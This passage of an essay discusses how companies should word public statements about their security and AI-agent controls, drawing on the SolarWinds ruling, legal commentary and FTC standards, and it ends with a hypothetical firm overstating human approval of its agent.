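A cautious lawyer could conclude from the SolarWinds ruling that a company should say very little about its security. The case continued because of the company's detailed Security Statement, while the claims based on general praise in podcasts and press releases failed. Debevoise & Plimpton note that regulators, customers and journalists can more easily test a specific statement, such as one that an agent "reviews contracts". Judge Engelmayer also accepted that describing a risk in great detail may help attackers.

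But the podcasts escaped liability because no reasonable investor would have relied on them, so they told investors nothing useful. Eric Juergens, a partner at Debevoise, similarly criticizes risk factors that would fit 95 percent of companies. He told Bloomberg Government that tailoring disclosure to the company also makes SEC staff less likely to ask follow-up questions. Vague wording offers less protection outside securities law. The FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression, including what it merely implies, and a customer or insurer that asks a precise question will expect a precise answer.

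The second view is stronger if the company makes few claims and checks them. SolarWinds got into trouble because its practices allegedly didn't match its statement, and the detail in the statement mainly made the mismatch easier to show. Most companies should publish a small number of dated, limited statements and leave out anything that would help an intruder, such as the names of credentials or the routes between systems. Customers who need more detail can get it under a confidentiality agreement.

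Downes and colleagues also recommend that companies check public remarks by technology and security chiefs as carefully as those of the most senior executives. This advice is sensible even though Brown's blogs and podcasts did not count against him, because a security chief may be asked at a conference exactly how the company stops its agents.

If the engineer finds no evidence for a sentence, making it vaguer does not fix it. If Ferncliff replaced its claim about human approval with "industry-leading controls over AI", a hotel manager would still believe that someone had limited what Harbor could open.
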